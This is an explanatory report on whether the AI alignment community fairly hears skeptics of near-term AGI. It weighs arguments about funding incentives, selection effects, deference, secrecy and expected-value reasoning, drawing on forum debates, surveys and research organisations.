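# How the AI alignment field treats skeptics of AI capabilities

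## Who the alignment field is and what its skeptics claim

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Many people in the field expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and fear that humanity could lose control of it. Skeptics of AI capabilities think AGI is far off, or that the methods behind today's AI will not lead to it. If they are right, the field has misjudged how urgent its work is and may have misdirected a good deal of money. Some critics say that a close-knit community has excluded these skeptics. Its defenders answer that the skeptics have been heard but have not made a convincing case.

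"Alignment field" here means the researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. This is a narrower group than everyone who works on the harms of AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simpler idea that any project aiming to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find it in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations think and talk.

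### The field and its institutions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both treated AGI as a threat to humanity's survival. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, heavily influenced the field's later development. The people who now decide how to treat skeptics spent years in a field that most academics avoided. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

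Much of the field's argument happens on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, grew out of Yudkowsky's writings and describes its team as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good". The EA Forum, the effective altruists' blog and discussion board, launched in 2014, according to its *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs it, and had received over $34.7 million from the funder Open Philanthropy by August 2022, according to the forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry.

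Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It advises donors and makes grants, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and says it has worked on AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Transformer, a publication that gets most of its own funding from the same source, counts more than $205 million in Coefficient Giving grants since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The field now depends less on one donor than it did. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

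Four research organisations supply most of the numbers in the dispute.

- METR tests AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
- Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and computing power and runs benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* promises neutrality towards any agenda.
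- The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, develops methods for forecasting hard, long-run questions and tests them in large experiments.
- The AI Futures Project forecasts AI development and writes scenarios, most famously *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs it.

These organisations hold different views on when AGI will come. The AI Futures Project believes it may be only a few years away. METR does not commit to a date and writes that AI will probably do most of what humans can do "at some point". It used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits as a future ability, but removed it because AI systems can now do it. Epoch AI received four grants from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024, worth about $13.2 million by the figures in its *Our Funding*. Yet its director reports in *What is Epoch?* (2025)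 that the staff disagree even about whether advancing AI will benefit society.

### Terms that the dispute turns on

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change the date when it would be said to arrive. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and test models with versions of the tests psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this standard is demanding because brilliance in some abilities cannot make up for a gap in another.

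Other writers want a different standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum essay, considers a standard that is easier to verify, AI that could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. But the forecast then depends on the last 1%, and people may keep those jobs for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. A forecast is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, since two people who name the same year may disagree about what AI will be able to do by then.

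Timelines are forecasts of when AGI or some similar milestone will arrive, and a "short" timeline predicts that it will arrive soon. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the EA-linked careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how one such forecast changed. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected someone to announce the first general AI system in July 2031. A year later, they expected it in November 2033.

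A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions that would resolve within months to a year (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Tetlock's team won, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the win partly to "super forecasters", top performers whom they grouped into elite teams. Superforecasters' record therefore covers short-term questions. Nobody has shown that their skill carries over to forecasting AGI, and *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute* lists long-run outcomes among the gaps in the science of forecasting.

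A selection effect is a bias that arises because people joined a group on account of the very belief that someone then measures in it. A person who expects AGI soon has a reason to take a job in alignment. A person who expects it in fifty years will mostly do something else. A poll of alignment researchers would lean towards short timelines even if short timelines were wrong. (A poll of people who write books against AI hype would have the opposite problem.)

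Deference means adopting a view because trusted people hold it. Everyone does it, since nobody can check everything, but it makes it hard to tell how much evidence agreement provides. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, an EA Forum post, raises the suspicion that all the community's knowledge about timelines comes from the same ten or so people. The number is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. If a hundred people say 2040 and ninety of them took the date from the other ten, a listener has heard only ten independent opinions. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines?* recommends deferring "mindfully", which requires much thought about the technical questions.

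### Doubt about capability and doubt about danger

A comment under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* describes the opposite fault, "anti-deference". For example, if Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, says that deep learning systems cannot support AGI, people in the field who do not take him seriously might expect AGI even sooner than before. The comment names Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker as skeptics of existential risk from AI "and/or speed of AI development".

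Capability skepticism and risk skepticism are separate views, and neither implies the other. Capability skepticism is the view that AGI is far off or that current methods will not produce it. Risk skepticism is the view that advanced AI, whenever it comes, is unlikely to cause catastrophe. For example, an engineer might think that language models are a dead end and that the right approach will take forty years to find, but that the resulting machine will be very hard to control. That engineer is a capability skeptic but not a risk skeptic. A company founder who expects AGI in three years and expects it to remain an obedient tool is skeptical only about the risk.

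Because of this distinction, a prize for essays arguing that AI is less dangerous than its funder believes may attract plenty of dissent and still offer nothing to the engineer. Some capability skeptics also work with people in the field. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and others. The paper stresses both rapid progress and the "substantial gap" that remained before AGI in 2025.

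### Four things capability skeptics say

The simplest skeptical claim is that AGI is decades away. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave a podcast interview titled "AGI is still 30 years away". Someone can hold this view without believing in any technical barrier. Wiblin, who is not this kind of skeptic, gives an argument that would support it. He argues that AI has grown by drawing chips, electricity and engineers away from the rest of the economy, and that at current growth rates there will be little left to draw on by about 2032. Training a single model might by then cost $1 trillion or more. If AGI has not arrived by that point, further progress would depend mainly on how fast people can build chip factories and improve the chips.

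Other skeptics say that current methods lack something essential. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says it is continual learning. A new employee gets much better in the first few months, while a model given the same job soon stops improving. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave an interview whose title calls large language models a dead end. Some evidence from 2025 supported the skeptics. Companies had trained "reasoning models" by having them attempt hard problems many times and rewarding correct answers. Enthusiasts hoped that skill in mathematics and coding would spread to messier work such as booking a flight, but Wiblin says it mostly did not. The training was also inefficient, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Wiblin counters that each earlier method ran into diminishing returns too, and the companies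 found another. Even if skeptics are right that something is missing, they have not shown how long it will take to find, and somebody might find it next year.

Skeptics also claim that benchmarks do not capture what matters. METR's time horizons rose steeply in 2025, but Wiblin attributes a large part of the rise to models spending far more computation on each task, which in some cases cost as much per hour as a human engineer. Software tasks are also only one part of AI research, so a model could master them without speeding up the rest. People inside the alignment field share some of this worry. Hendrycks and colleagues built their tests around separate mental abilities because models might pass more general tasks through "compensatory strategies".

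The last claim is that economic effects will lag far behind capability. Patel, whom Wiblin quotes, says models have become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people with long timelines. Someone could accept that AGI will exist in 2030 and still expect offices to look much the same in 2035. The argument also applies inside AI companies. If AI writes 90% of a company's code while improvements get harder to find, the extra labour may only keep research moving at its old speed.

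All four claims are more careful than one that Wiblin finds among media and academic commentators, that AI progress has more or less stopped and the products are basically useless. Wiblin calls that view completely misguided, and AI progress in 2026 has left little support for it, but this doesn't settle whether any of the other four claims is true.

### Five tests of a fair hearing

The field has no agreed way to tell whether it has listened to someone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes formal rules, such as mandatory public sharing of research materials, so that outsiders can challenge the field's claims. Whether anyone attends to the challenge is a further matter. The following five tests are this report's own, and nobody in the field has signed up to them:

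- Admission: can skeptics post, enter contests and get invitations?
- Engagement: do people answer them on the substance of the argument?
- Correction: when skeptics find an error, does somebody fix it?
- Reward: do skeptics receive money, jobs and standing?
- Influence: do forecasts or budgets move?

The admission rules of the field's forums are easy to check but can be misread, because high standards may exclude skeptics and believers alike. A LessWrong moderator told a newcomer that the site has "particularly high standards for the internet" and even higher ones for posts about AI. The Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer notes that a professional job in alignment is not enough. Such rules count against the field only if skeptics are admitted less often than believers who write equally well.

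In 2025 Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Apparently referring to Mechanize, the EA Forum user casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that organisations should "be more careful about who they hire" as forecasting researchers. The complaint was about helping to speed up AI, not about long timelines. But Besiroglu also holds long timelines, so an employer who screened out people willing to speed up AI could end up with fewer people who hold long timelines.

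Influence is the test of fair treatment most likely to mislead, because a bad argument should not change anyone's mind. If a skeptic enters a contest, receives a careful reply that exposes a mistake, and the funder's forecast stays the same, the process has worked. An unchanged forecast suggests unfairness only alongside other evidence, such as a reply that missed the point or an error that nobody fixed. A changed forecast is also ambiguous. The Metaculus date moved more than two years later during 2025, which Wiblin tentatively attributes largely to technical results. Skeptics who had predicted those results may deserve credit for the change, or the forecasters may have read the results for themselves.

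On every test, a bold claim that AGI is close should need as much support as an equally bold claim that it is far away. For example, the first version of the *AI 2027* authors' forecasting model did not account for AI improvements getting harder to find, and when they added this, their timelines lengthened by one to two years. A reader who would have sent back a skeptic's model over an omission that large should have sent this one back too. Likewise, someone who says that language models will never reach AGI should define AGI and give some idea of what a language model would have to do to prove the claim wrong.

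## The case that the field screens out skeptics

The people who make this case describe incentives and habits that would leave the field with few capability skeptics even if all its members were honest. They mostly do not accuse anyone of banning skeptics. A well-known version is *The AI Timelines Scam*, a July 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Although the title suggests deliberate fraud, Taylor explained in the comments that these dynamics operate regardless of how aware people are of them, and often depend on people staying unaware.

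### Money, secrecy and complaints about critics

Taylor's first argument is about funding. The leader of an AI project who wants a large grant has to claim that the project is worth the money, and it is worth more if AGI is within reach. Leaders who predict AGI soon therefore raise more than leaders who predict it later. This can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies, because cautious leaders end up with smaller projects.

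Taylor mainly had AI developers in mind, but the alignment field has a similar incentive. A charity that guards against AGI can make a stronger appeal if AGI is ten years away than if it is fifty. One commenter on the essay added that think tanks and universities gain whenever people believe a new technology is dangerous enough to need expert guidance.

Some of this behaviour has an innocent explanation. In a paper on how to spread work on a risk over time, Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that an extra hour of work is worth more if the problem arrives early, since fewer people will have worked on it by then. A funder that gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a decade could therefore sensibly spend far more than 10% of its budget on that possibility. This makes grants for urgent work weak evidence that the funder's forecasts are distorted.

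The second argument is that secrecy prevents skeptics from checking the reasons behind a forecast. Taylor describes an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them would help others build it sooner. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but skeptics cannot find the mistake in an unpublished argument, and confidence in its conclusion can still spread. A commenter gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with savings that did not add up. The Soviets built a copy because they trusted that the Americans had a better, secret reason. Another commenter suggested, as a partial remedy, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say what share of their confidence rests on undisclosed reasons, so that skeptics at least know how much of the forecast they can challenge.

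Taylor's third argument is that people fault critics of AI for their tone, for where they published, or for offering no alternative, none of which bears on whether the critics are right. A critic can correctly identify a problem without knowing how to solve it.

Taylor gives two main examples. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation, and AI researchers responded with derision. In 2018 Gary Marcus quoted the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying that deep learning needed to be extended to tasks such as reasoning, and called this "not unlike" what Marcus had been saying since 2012. Researchers on Twitter accused Marcus of claiming credit, and Taylor took their replies as a sign of how the AI field treats its critics.

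The Marcus example is weaker than it looks. As one reader pointed out, the tweet mostly amounted to "I told you so", which gave people little technical content to answer. One of the researchers Taylor quoted also wrote in with missing context, and described Marcus as the more optimistic of the two about near-term AGI. So at least one of the people criticising Marcus was more skeptical of AI capabilities than Marcus.

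Both examples also concern AI researchers at large. The alignment field did not exist in 1965, and the argument on Twitter was among machine learning researchers, many of whom had no connection with alignment. When Taylor wrote, it was respectable in that wider profession to predict that AGI was far away, and Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks had all done so publicly. The examples show that experts can treat critics badly, but showing that the alignment field does so requires evidence from that field.

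Taylor also wrote that the essay would have been very different, or would not exist, if the technical arguments that AGI is coming soon had merit. A reader who finds those arguments stronger than Taylor did has less reason to look for a hidden distortion. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that an equally compelling essay could allege bias towards long timelines.

### Why those who stay agree

A second argument is that the field could screen out skeptics even if nobody treated them badly. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made it in a 2023 "skepticism braindump". Sempere was mainly disputing high estimates of risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, so much of the essay is skepticism about risk. But the argument also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and Sempere concluded that AGI was not particularly likely to arrive soon.

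Sempere argues that selection affects arguments as well as people. Those who find the case for worrying about AI strong join the field and write more arguments for it, while those who find it weak rarely spend years refuting it. After a decade or two, the field has a prepared answer to every common objection, and nobody has put comparable effort into the other side. Sempere quotes a discussion among Samotsvety members that compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time critics and so feel they are winning the argument. A neuroscientist who doubts that adding layers to a network will produce human abilities may put the objection badly in a short conversation, and nobody funds the years of work that might make it much better.

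A comment under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* cites a survey of philosophers in which 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents. Most of the gap is more likely to come from believers being keener to study religion than from the study of religion persuading people that God exists.

The effect can be large even when skeptics face only a mild disincentive and nobody silences them. Suppose 1,000 people hear the case that AGI is near, and 300 find it convincing. One in five of those 300 joins the field, but only one in a hundred of the other 700 does. The field then has 60 members who think AGI is near and 7 who don't, so about 90% of members are convinced, although 70% of the people who heard the case were not. If 5% of the convinced members and 30% of the unconvinced ones then leave each year, the share who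 think AGI is near passes 95% within three years.

Now suppose the case is much better and convinces 800 of the 1,000. With the same joining rates, the field gets 160 believers and 2 skeptics, so 99% agree. Someone who hears that nearly everyone in the field agrees can barely tell whether the case persuades 30% of people or 80%.

Recruitment may strengthen the effect. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post, describes the growth of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. These programmes aim to get people working on AI risk, so organisers have an incentive to worry less about whether the arguments are solid. Many organisers are also not experts in machine learning. Sempere adds that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. He reads this as a sign of social pressure, since taking people away from their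 usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt their hosts' beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. They may also hear better arguments there, and an outside observer would see the same result. Sempere admits to reacting largely to a worldview that was common in part of the community between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody still holds.

A selection effect cannot show that the selected people are wrong. Biologists who argue with creationists also have an answer to every objection, and they are right. Someone replying to Sempere's argument also pointed out that some people do work on the skeptics' side, because academics get credit for papers that expose the limits of existing AI methods. Still, a skeptic who loses an argument inside the field may have lost only because the other side was better prepared.

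### Many voices, few judgements

Even the people who stay may not have reached their views independently. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked users of LessWrong and the EA Forum to name the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

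Some of the people named here hold overlapping views. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's "bio anchors" model because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke called this the Open Philanthropy cluster but said the name wasn't meant to make a substantive point. Still, two of its members worked for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, so a skeptic seeking a grant could encounter the same assumptions there as on the forums.

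The high number of people who named themselves surprised Clarke and seems to count against the charge, but anyone could answer the survey, and people with views of their own may have been more eager to. The line between deferring and thinking for oneself is also vague. One respondent later recalled probably claiming an independent view that came partly from confusion and partly from beliefs picked up from people around them. The respondent also remembered Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five to seven years. Those forecasts were a decade or more apart, so deference did not push everyone towards one date. But none of the five people named most often was known for arguing that AGI is out of reach of current methods.

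Economists call the extreme case an information cascade. Suppose AGI seems equally likely to come soon or late at first, and each person then gets a private clue that is right two times in three. People announce their views in turn, and the first two both say "soon". The third person's clue points to "late", but two clues outweigh one, so the third person sensibly says "soon" as well. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own clues. A newcomer who hears a hundred people say "soon" has learned only two people's clues, and there is a one in five chance that both are wrong. If all hundred had reported their own clues and still agreed, an error would be practically impossible.

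Another comment under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* cites experiments by the economists Anderson and Holt (1998), who found that cascades form consistently in the laboratory and that some lead to the wrong answer. Unlike these subjects, real forecasters can also exchange reasons, but the commenter doubts how much this helps. Listeners may believe a technical argument persuaded them when they were really trusting the person who made it, and they seldom hear the counterarguments the speaker left out.

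Another commenter there, Evan Gaensbauer, tried to trace a belief to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI was about to pass some threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. So deference can give people a true belief they can't defend, and a skeptic who asks them for evidence will not get any.

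Some people inside the field accept part of this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the community had made, and their answers included being too insular and doing too little independent thinking. Deference also means that a skeptic may have far more effect by persuading Cotra than by persuading ten ordinary members.

### A study from outside

The social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues brought several of these concerns together in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. It appeared in a special issue of an online journal, First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). The study asks how the field develops and maintains itself as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this happens:

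- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues claim that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in AI safety. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. This student never needs to meet a capability skeptic, and the people who judge the student's work may well have followed the same path.

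*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* concludes from a study it describes as an ethnography that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Working outside universities may add to this. Transformer suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

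Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums of money. Some computer science professors used grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to take a semester off from teaching, and saw the grants as ordinary research money. Ahmed also said that forum users sometimes advised one another to leave out a project's links to effective altruism. If people follow this advice, outsiders may mistake several connected voices for independent ones, which is the cascade problem on a larger scale.

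The study has clear limits as evidence about capability skeptics. It examines how the community sustains itself, so it does not compare how skeptics and believers fare when their work is equally good. It deliberately leaves parallel communities mostly aside, and any close-knit academic discipline might look similar if studied the same way. The study's criticism of the field is also largely about priorities. In the interview, Ahmed urged policymakers to turn from speculative risks to more tractable problems, which is different from arguing that AGI is far off.

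The special issue was itself insular. Its editors told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere, partly because reviewers thought them too negative about the AI community. The editors set up a "supportive" review process in which contributors reviewed each other's papers. That may have been a fair response to unfair reviewers, but it resembles what critics say the alignment field did when academics dismissed it.

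### What each mechanism predicts

Much of the evidence these critics cite would also exist if the skeptics were wrong. Weak arguments should get few votes and little money, and people in a field that is right should mostly agree with each other. More useful tests would compare how the field treats skeptics and equally careful believers, or compare the views of its members with those of equally knowledgeable outsiders.

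| Mechanism | What we should see if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People who give near dates raise more for work of similar quality | Funders knowingly pay capability skeptics and keep paying them |
| Secrecy | Forecasters withhold the reasons that matter most | Forecasters publish their models, and outsiders find errors in them |
| Complaints about critics | Replies to skeptics dwell on tone and motive more than replies to equally blunt believers | Replies answer the argument and concede good points |
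| Selection | Members expect AGI much sooner than equally informed people who did not choose the field | Outsiders who study the arguments closely move towards the field's dates |
| Deference | Many forecasts shift soon after a few prominent people change theirs | Members hold varied dates and can give their own reasons |
| Closed institutions | Prizes and attention go to critics who already share the field's assumptions | Judges reward outsiders who reject those assumptions |

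Selection will be the hardest of these to test, because most of the people whose opinions would settle the matter have left the field or never joined it. The best substitute is evidence from people who were paid or assigned to study the arguments and had no prior wish to work on AI risk. They also need enough time to develop their objections, since a few hours of reading would put them in the same position as the neuroscientist in the short conversation.

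## The case that skeptics are heard and judged on their arguments

Others argue that capability skeptics have been heard and have mostly failed to persuade. Scott Alexander gave an early version of this argument in 2019, in a long comment under Taylor's essay. He agreed that businesses are probably too optimistic about when AGI will arrive, but replied that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". He argued that industry's bias is irrelevant to the alignment field's predicted dates unless the field took those dates from industry. He added that he could just as easily find a group, such as a religious one, biased towards believing that AI will never happen, and that this bias wouldn't show that AGI is near.

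Alexander also thought Taylor had considered the pressures on only one side. People who expected AGI soon had long feared that colleagues would call them cranks, so each side could claim it was being silenced. He compared Taylor's essay to one that lists all the reasons Americans might be biased towards the Democratic Party but leaves out any bias towards the Republicans. Taylor conceded that fear of ridicule favours mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, and belongs in the same model as the other distortions. They did not settle which pressures were stronger overall, and neither had measured this.

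Other commenters gave reasons why a career in AI might favour caution. Researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding collapsed after years of inflated promises, worried that another round of hype would end the same way. One commenter thought the most comfortable position for a researcher was that AGI is very far away but narrow applications will be profound, because it lets the researcher take credit for important work without having to think about the dangers.

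Alexander had also said that most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, away from commercial hype. Sarah Constantin, another commenter, replied that nonprofits benefit from alarm even more than businesses do. This weakens Alexander's defence, though an incentive to exaggerate danger is only partly an incentive to say that AGI is close.

Skeptics are not the only ones who feel shut out. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had let a forecast of about 30 years to AGI control its funding, and had promoted it "at the expense of saner beliefs", by which he meant shorter timelines and a higher risk of ruin. He said that inviting dissenters to give talks would not impress him, because only power over money and publicity counted. Skeptics often judge Open Philanthropy by the same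 standard. Both complaints could be justified if it favoured a middle view, but the two sides can't both be right that it leaned towards the other.

### Reasons that believers keep to themselves

Taylor objected to secrecy because skeptics cannot check a hidden argument. The LessWrong user Vaniver pointed out that secrecy can also hurt the people keeping the argument secret. Suppose Alice worries about biological weapons and avoids the subject in public, in case terrorists get ideas. Someone then writes that such weapons are very hard to make and that countermeasures waste money. Alice will not reply by explaining how to make one, so readers see the skeptic's confident claim without a rebuttal.

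The same can happen with AGI. A researcher might expect it soon because two existing techniques would work well together, but saying so would invite someone to combine them. A skeptic who thinks they won't work together can explain why without that risk. The public debate would then include all of the skeptic's case but only part of the believer's.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a 2018 talk hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously, but they insisted on confidentiality because they feared other actors would see AI as important to get involved in but not as dangerous.

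Public debate can lag far behind private debate, as it did with a report by Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might speed up its own development. The report pointed to much shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast. Someone who worked on the model says the basic argument existed by December 2021, but the report came out only after ChatGPT launched about a year later. A former researcher at one of Open Philanthropy's grantees attributes the delay to expert review and doubts that anyone was hiding the conclusion. Still, outsiders spent that year arguing against a forecast that some insiders already had reason to shorten.

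Secrecy is a poor defence in an argument, however, because anyone can claim to have secret reasons. Another commenter under Taylor's essay observed that Alice can neither share what she knows nor explain why she can't, so outsiders have to trust her. A partial remedy is to publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a text, so that when the writer later releases the text, anyone can check that it matches. This would not help a skeptic at the time, but it would show afterwards whether the writer had good reasons or was bluffing. The asymmetry has also shrunk, now that forecasters with short timelines publish detailed scenarios and models.

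### What a community may treat as settled

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked how seriously to take the hypothesis that the site was totally wrong about AI, including how likely AI was to have little impact on the world by 2100. A respondent put that last question in "the settled-questions bin next to theism". The respondent argued that people working at the frontier of a subject need somewhere they can take the basics for granted, even if the general public still disputes them. This is a good practical point, because a group trying to work out how to supervise a very capable AI system will get nowhere if every meeting starts with whether such a system is possible.

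But telling newcomers to learn the basics first can also protect a community's errors. Another respondent imagined a LessWrong that had begun as a site obsessed with the dangers of time travel. Its persuasive writers would react with horror to each new quantum experiment, and anyone who pointed out the holes in their case would get no traction. Members of that site could give newcomers the same advice.

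The time-travel critic got replies to the arguments themselves, which is what a fair hearing requires. The critic argued that nature has no example of a mind that keeps redesigning itself. Others replied that nature has no steam engines or transistors either, and that humans have not redesigned their own brains because neuroscience is hard. The critic also asked why people so rarely considered an AI that was only as smart as a human. Someone replied that such an AI could still run a thousand times faster and copy itself. This exchange is weaker evidence of how the field treats capability skeptics, because the critic expected humans to build intelligent machines eventually and mainly doubted that the machines would improve themselves or take over.

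Another user disliked the comparison with theism and suggested a better reason to call the question settled, which is that it is really easy to answer because AI has already had an enormous impact. By that standard, a community may close a question when any member can give a newcomer a short and convincing answer. Members can do this for "Will AI matter this century?" but not for "Will AGI arrive within ten years?", since well-informed people still disagree about it. The case for settled questions therefore can't justify treating short timelines as the default. Yet a researcher at Epoch AI, whose own median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, wrote in 2025 that people often treated timelines of one to ten years as a "default position" that anyone who disagreed had to argue against.

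### Whether a wrong date would matter

A further defence is that the field could be wrong about when AGI will arrive and still be right to act. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made this argument to Yarrow Bouchard, an EA Forum writer who thinks near-term AGI is extremely unlikely. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), Bouchard hoped that a crash in AI investment would prompt soul-searching among effective altruists. Chappell asked whether Bouchard was assuming that people should prepare only for the most likely future. Such a rule would be disastrous in aviation, nuclear power or insurance. He thinks the useful question is whether there is "a sufficient chance of imminent AGI to warrant precautionary measures", and that a burst bubble would not make it unreasonable to have answered yes.

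Bouchard denied holding any such rule and had written about low-probability risks for at least a decade. The disagreement was about the probability. Many effective altruists seemed to Bouchard to put the chance of AGI within a decade at 50% or more, while Bouchard put it at much less than 0.05%. An error that large could divert money from work on pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare. It could also distort AI safety research, most of which assumes a particular kind of AI and may not apply if AGI comes from a different method.

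A made-up example shows when each of them is right. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people from 10% to 9.9%, but only if AGI arrives within a decade. Suppose also that a health charity can save a life for $5,000.

| Chance of AGI within a decade | Chance that the programme prevents the catastrophe | Expected cost per life saved |
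|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | $250 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $1,250 |
| 2.5% | 1 in 40,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $125,000 |

The break-even point is 2.5%, though different assumptions would move it a long way. A funder who says 50% when the right figure is 10% therefore still makes the right choice, but if the right figure is 0.1%, the funder pays 25 times as much per life as the health charity would. The 10% case fits the view of a commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, who agreed that effective altruists overestimate how near AGI is but thought a chance of 10% or more was enough to justify their work.

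Counting future generations does not fix the argument, because it also raises the value of preventing other causes of extinction. If another $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction from a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, the AI programme would lower extinction risk 50 times as much if the chance of AGI is 50%, but only a tenth as much if it is 0.1%. Chappell's principle therefore still supports the field's work if its estimate of that chance is moderately too high, but Bouchard alleged that the estimate was enormously too high.

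The example also leaves out any benefit if AGI arrives later. Safety research done today might still help in 2050, which would make the programme worth more than the bottom row shows. Bouchard thinks this benefit is small, because nobody yet knows enough about how AGI will work to prepare usefully, and the same money would achieve far more once they do. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of today's research would still apply if AGI were built with different methods.

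Open Philanthropy's history gives Chappell some support. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person familiar with its grants said most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. If so, the median timeline Yudkowsky attacked affected the grants less than he supposed.

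Chappell is also right that a single disappointment proves little. Suppose someone thinks the 50% and 0.1% forecasts are equally likely to be sound, and ten years pass without AGI. That outcome had a 50% chance under the first forecast and a 99.9% chance under the second, so there is still a one-in-three chance that the 50% forecast was sound. If AGI arrives, the 0.1% forecast was almost certainly unsound. Skeptics therefore need many resolved forecasts to win this argument, which may be why Chappell wanted more public bets. Bouchard was willing in principle but saw practical obstacles, including mistakes by the judge. If the judge has a 2% chance of ruling wrongly, someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance would expect to be about 20 times more likely to lose because of the judge's mistake than because AGI arrived.

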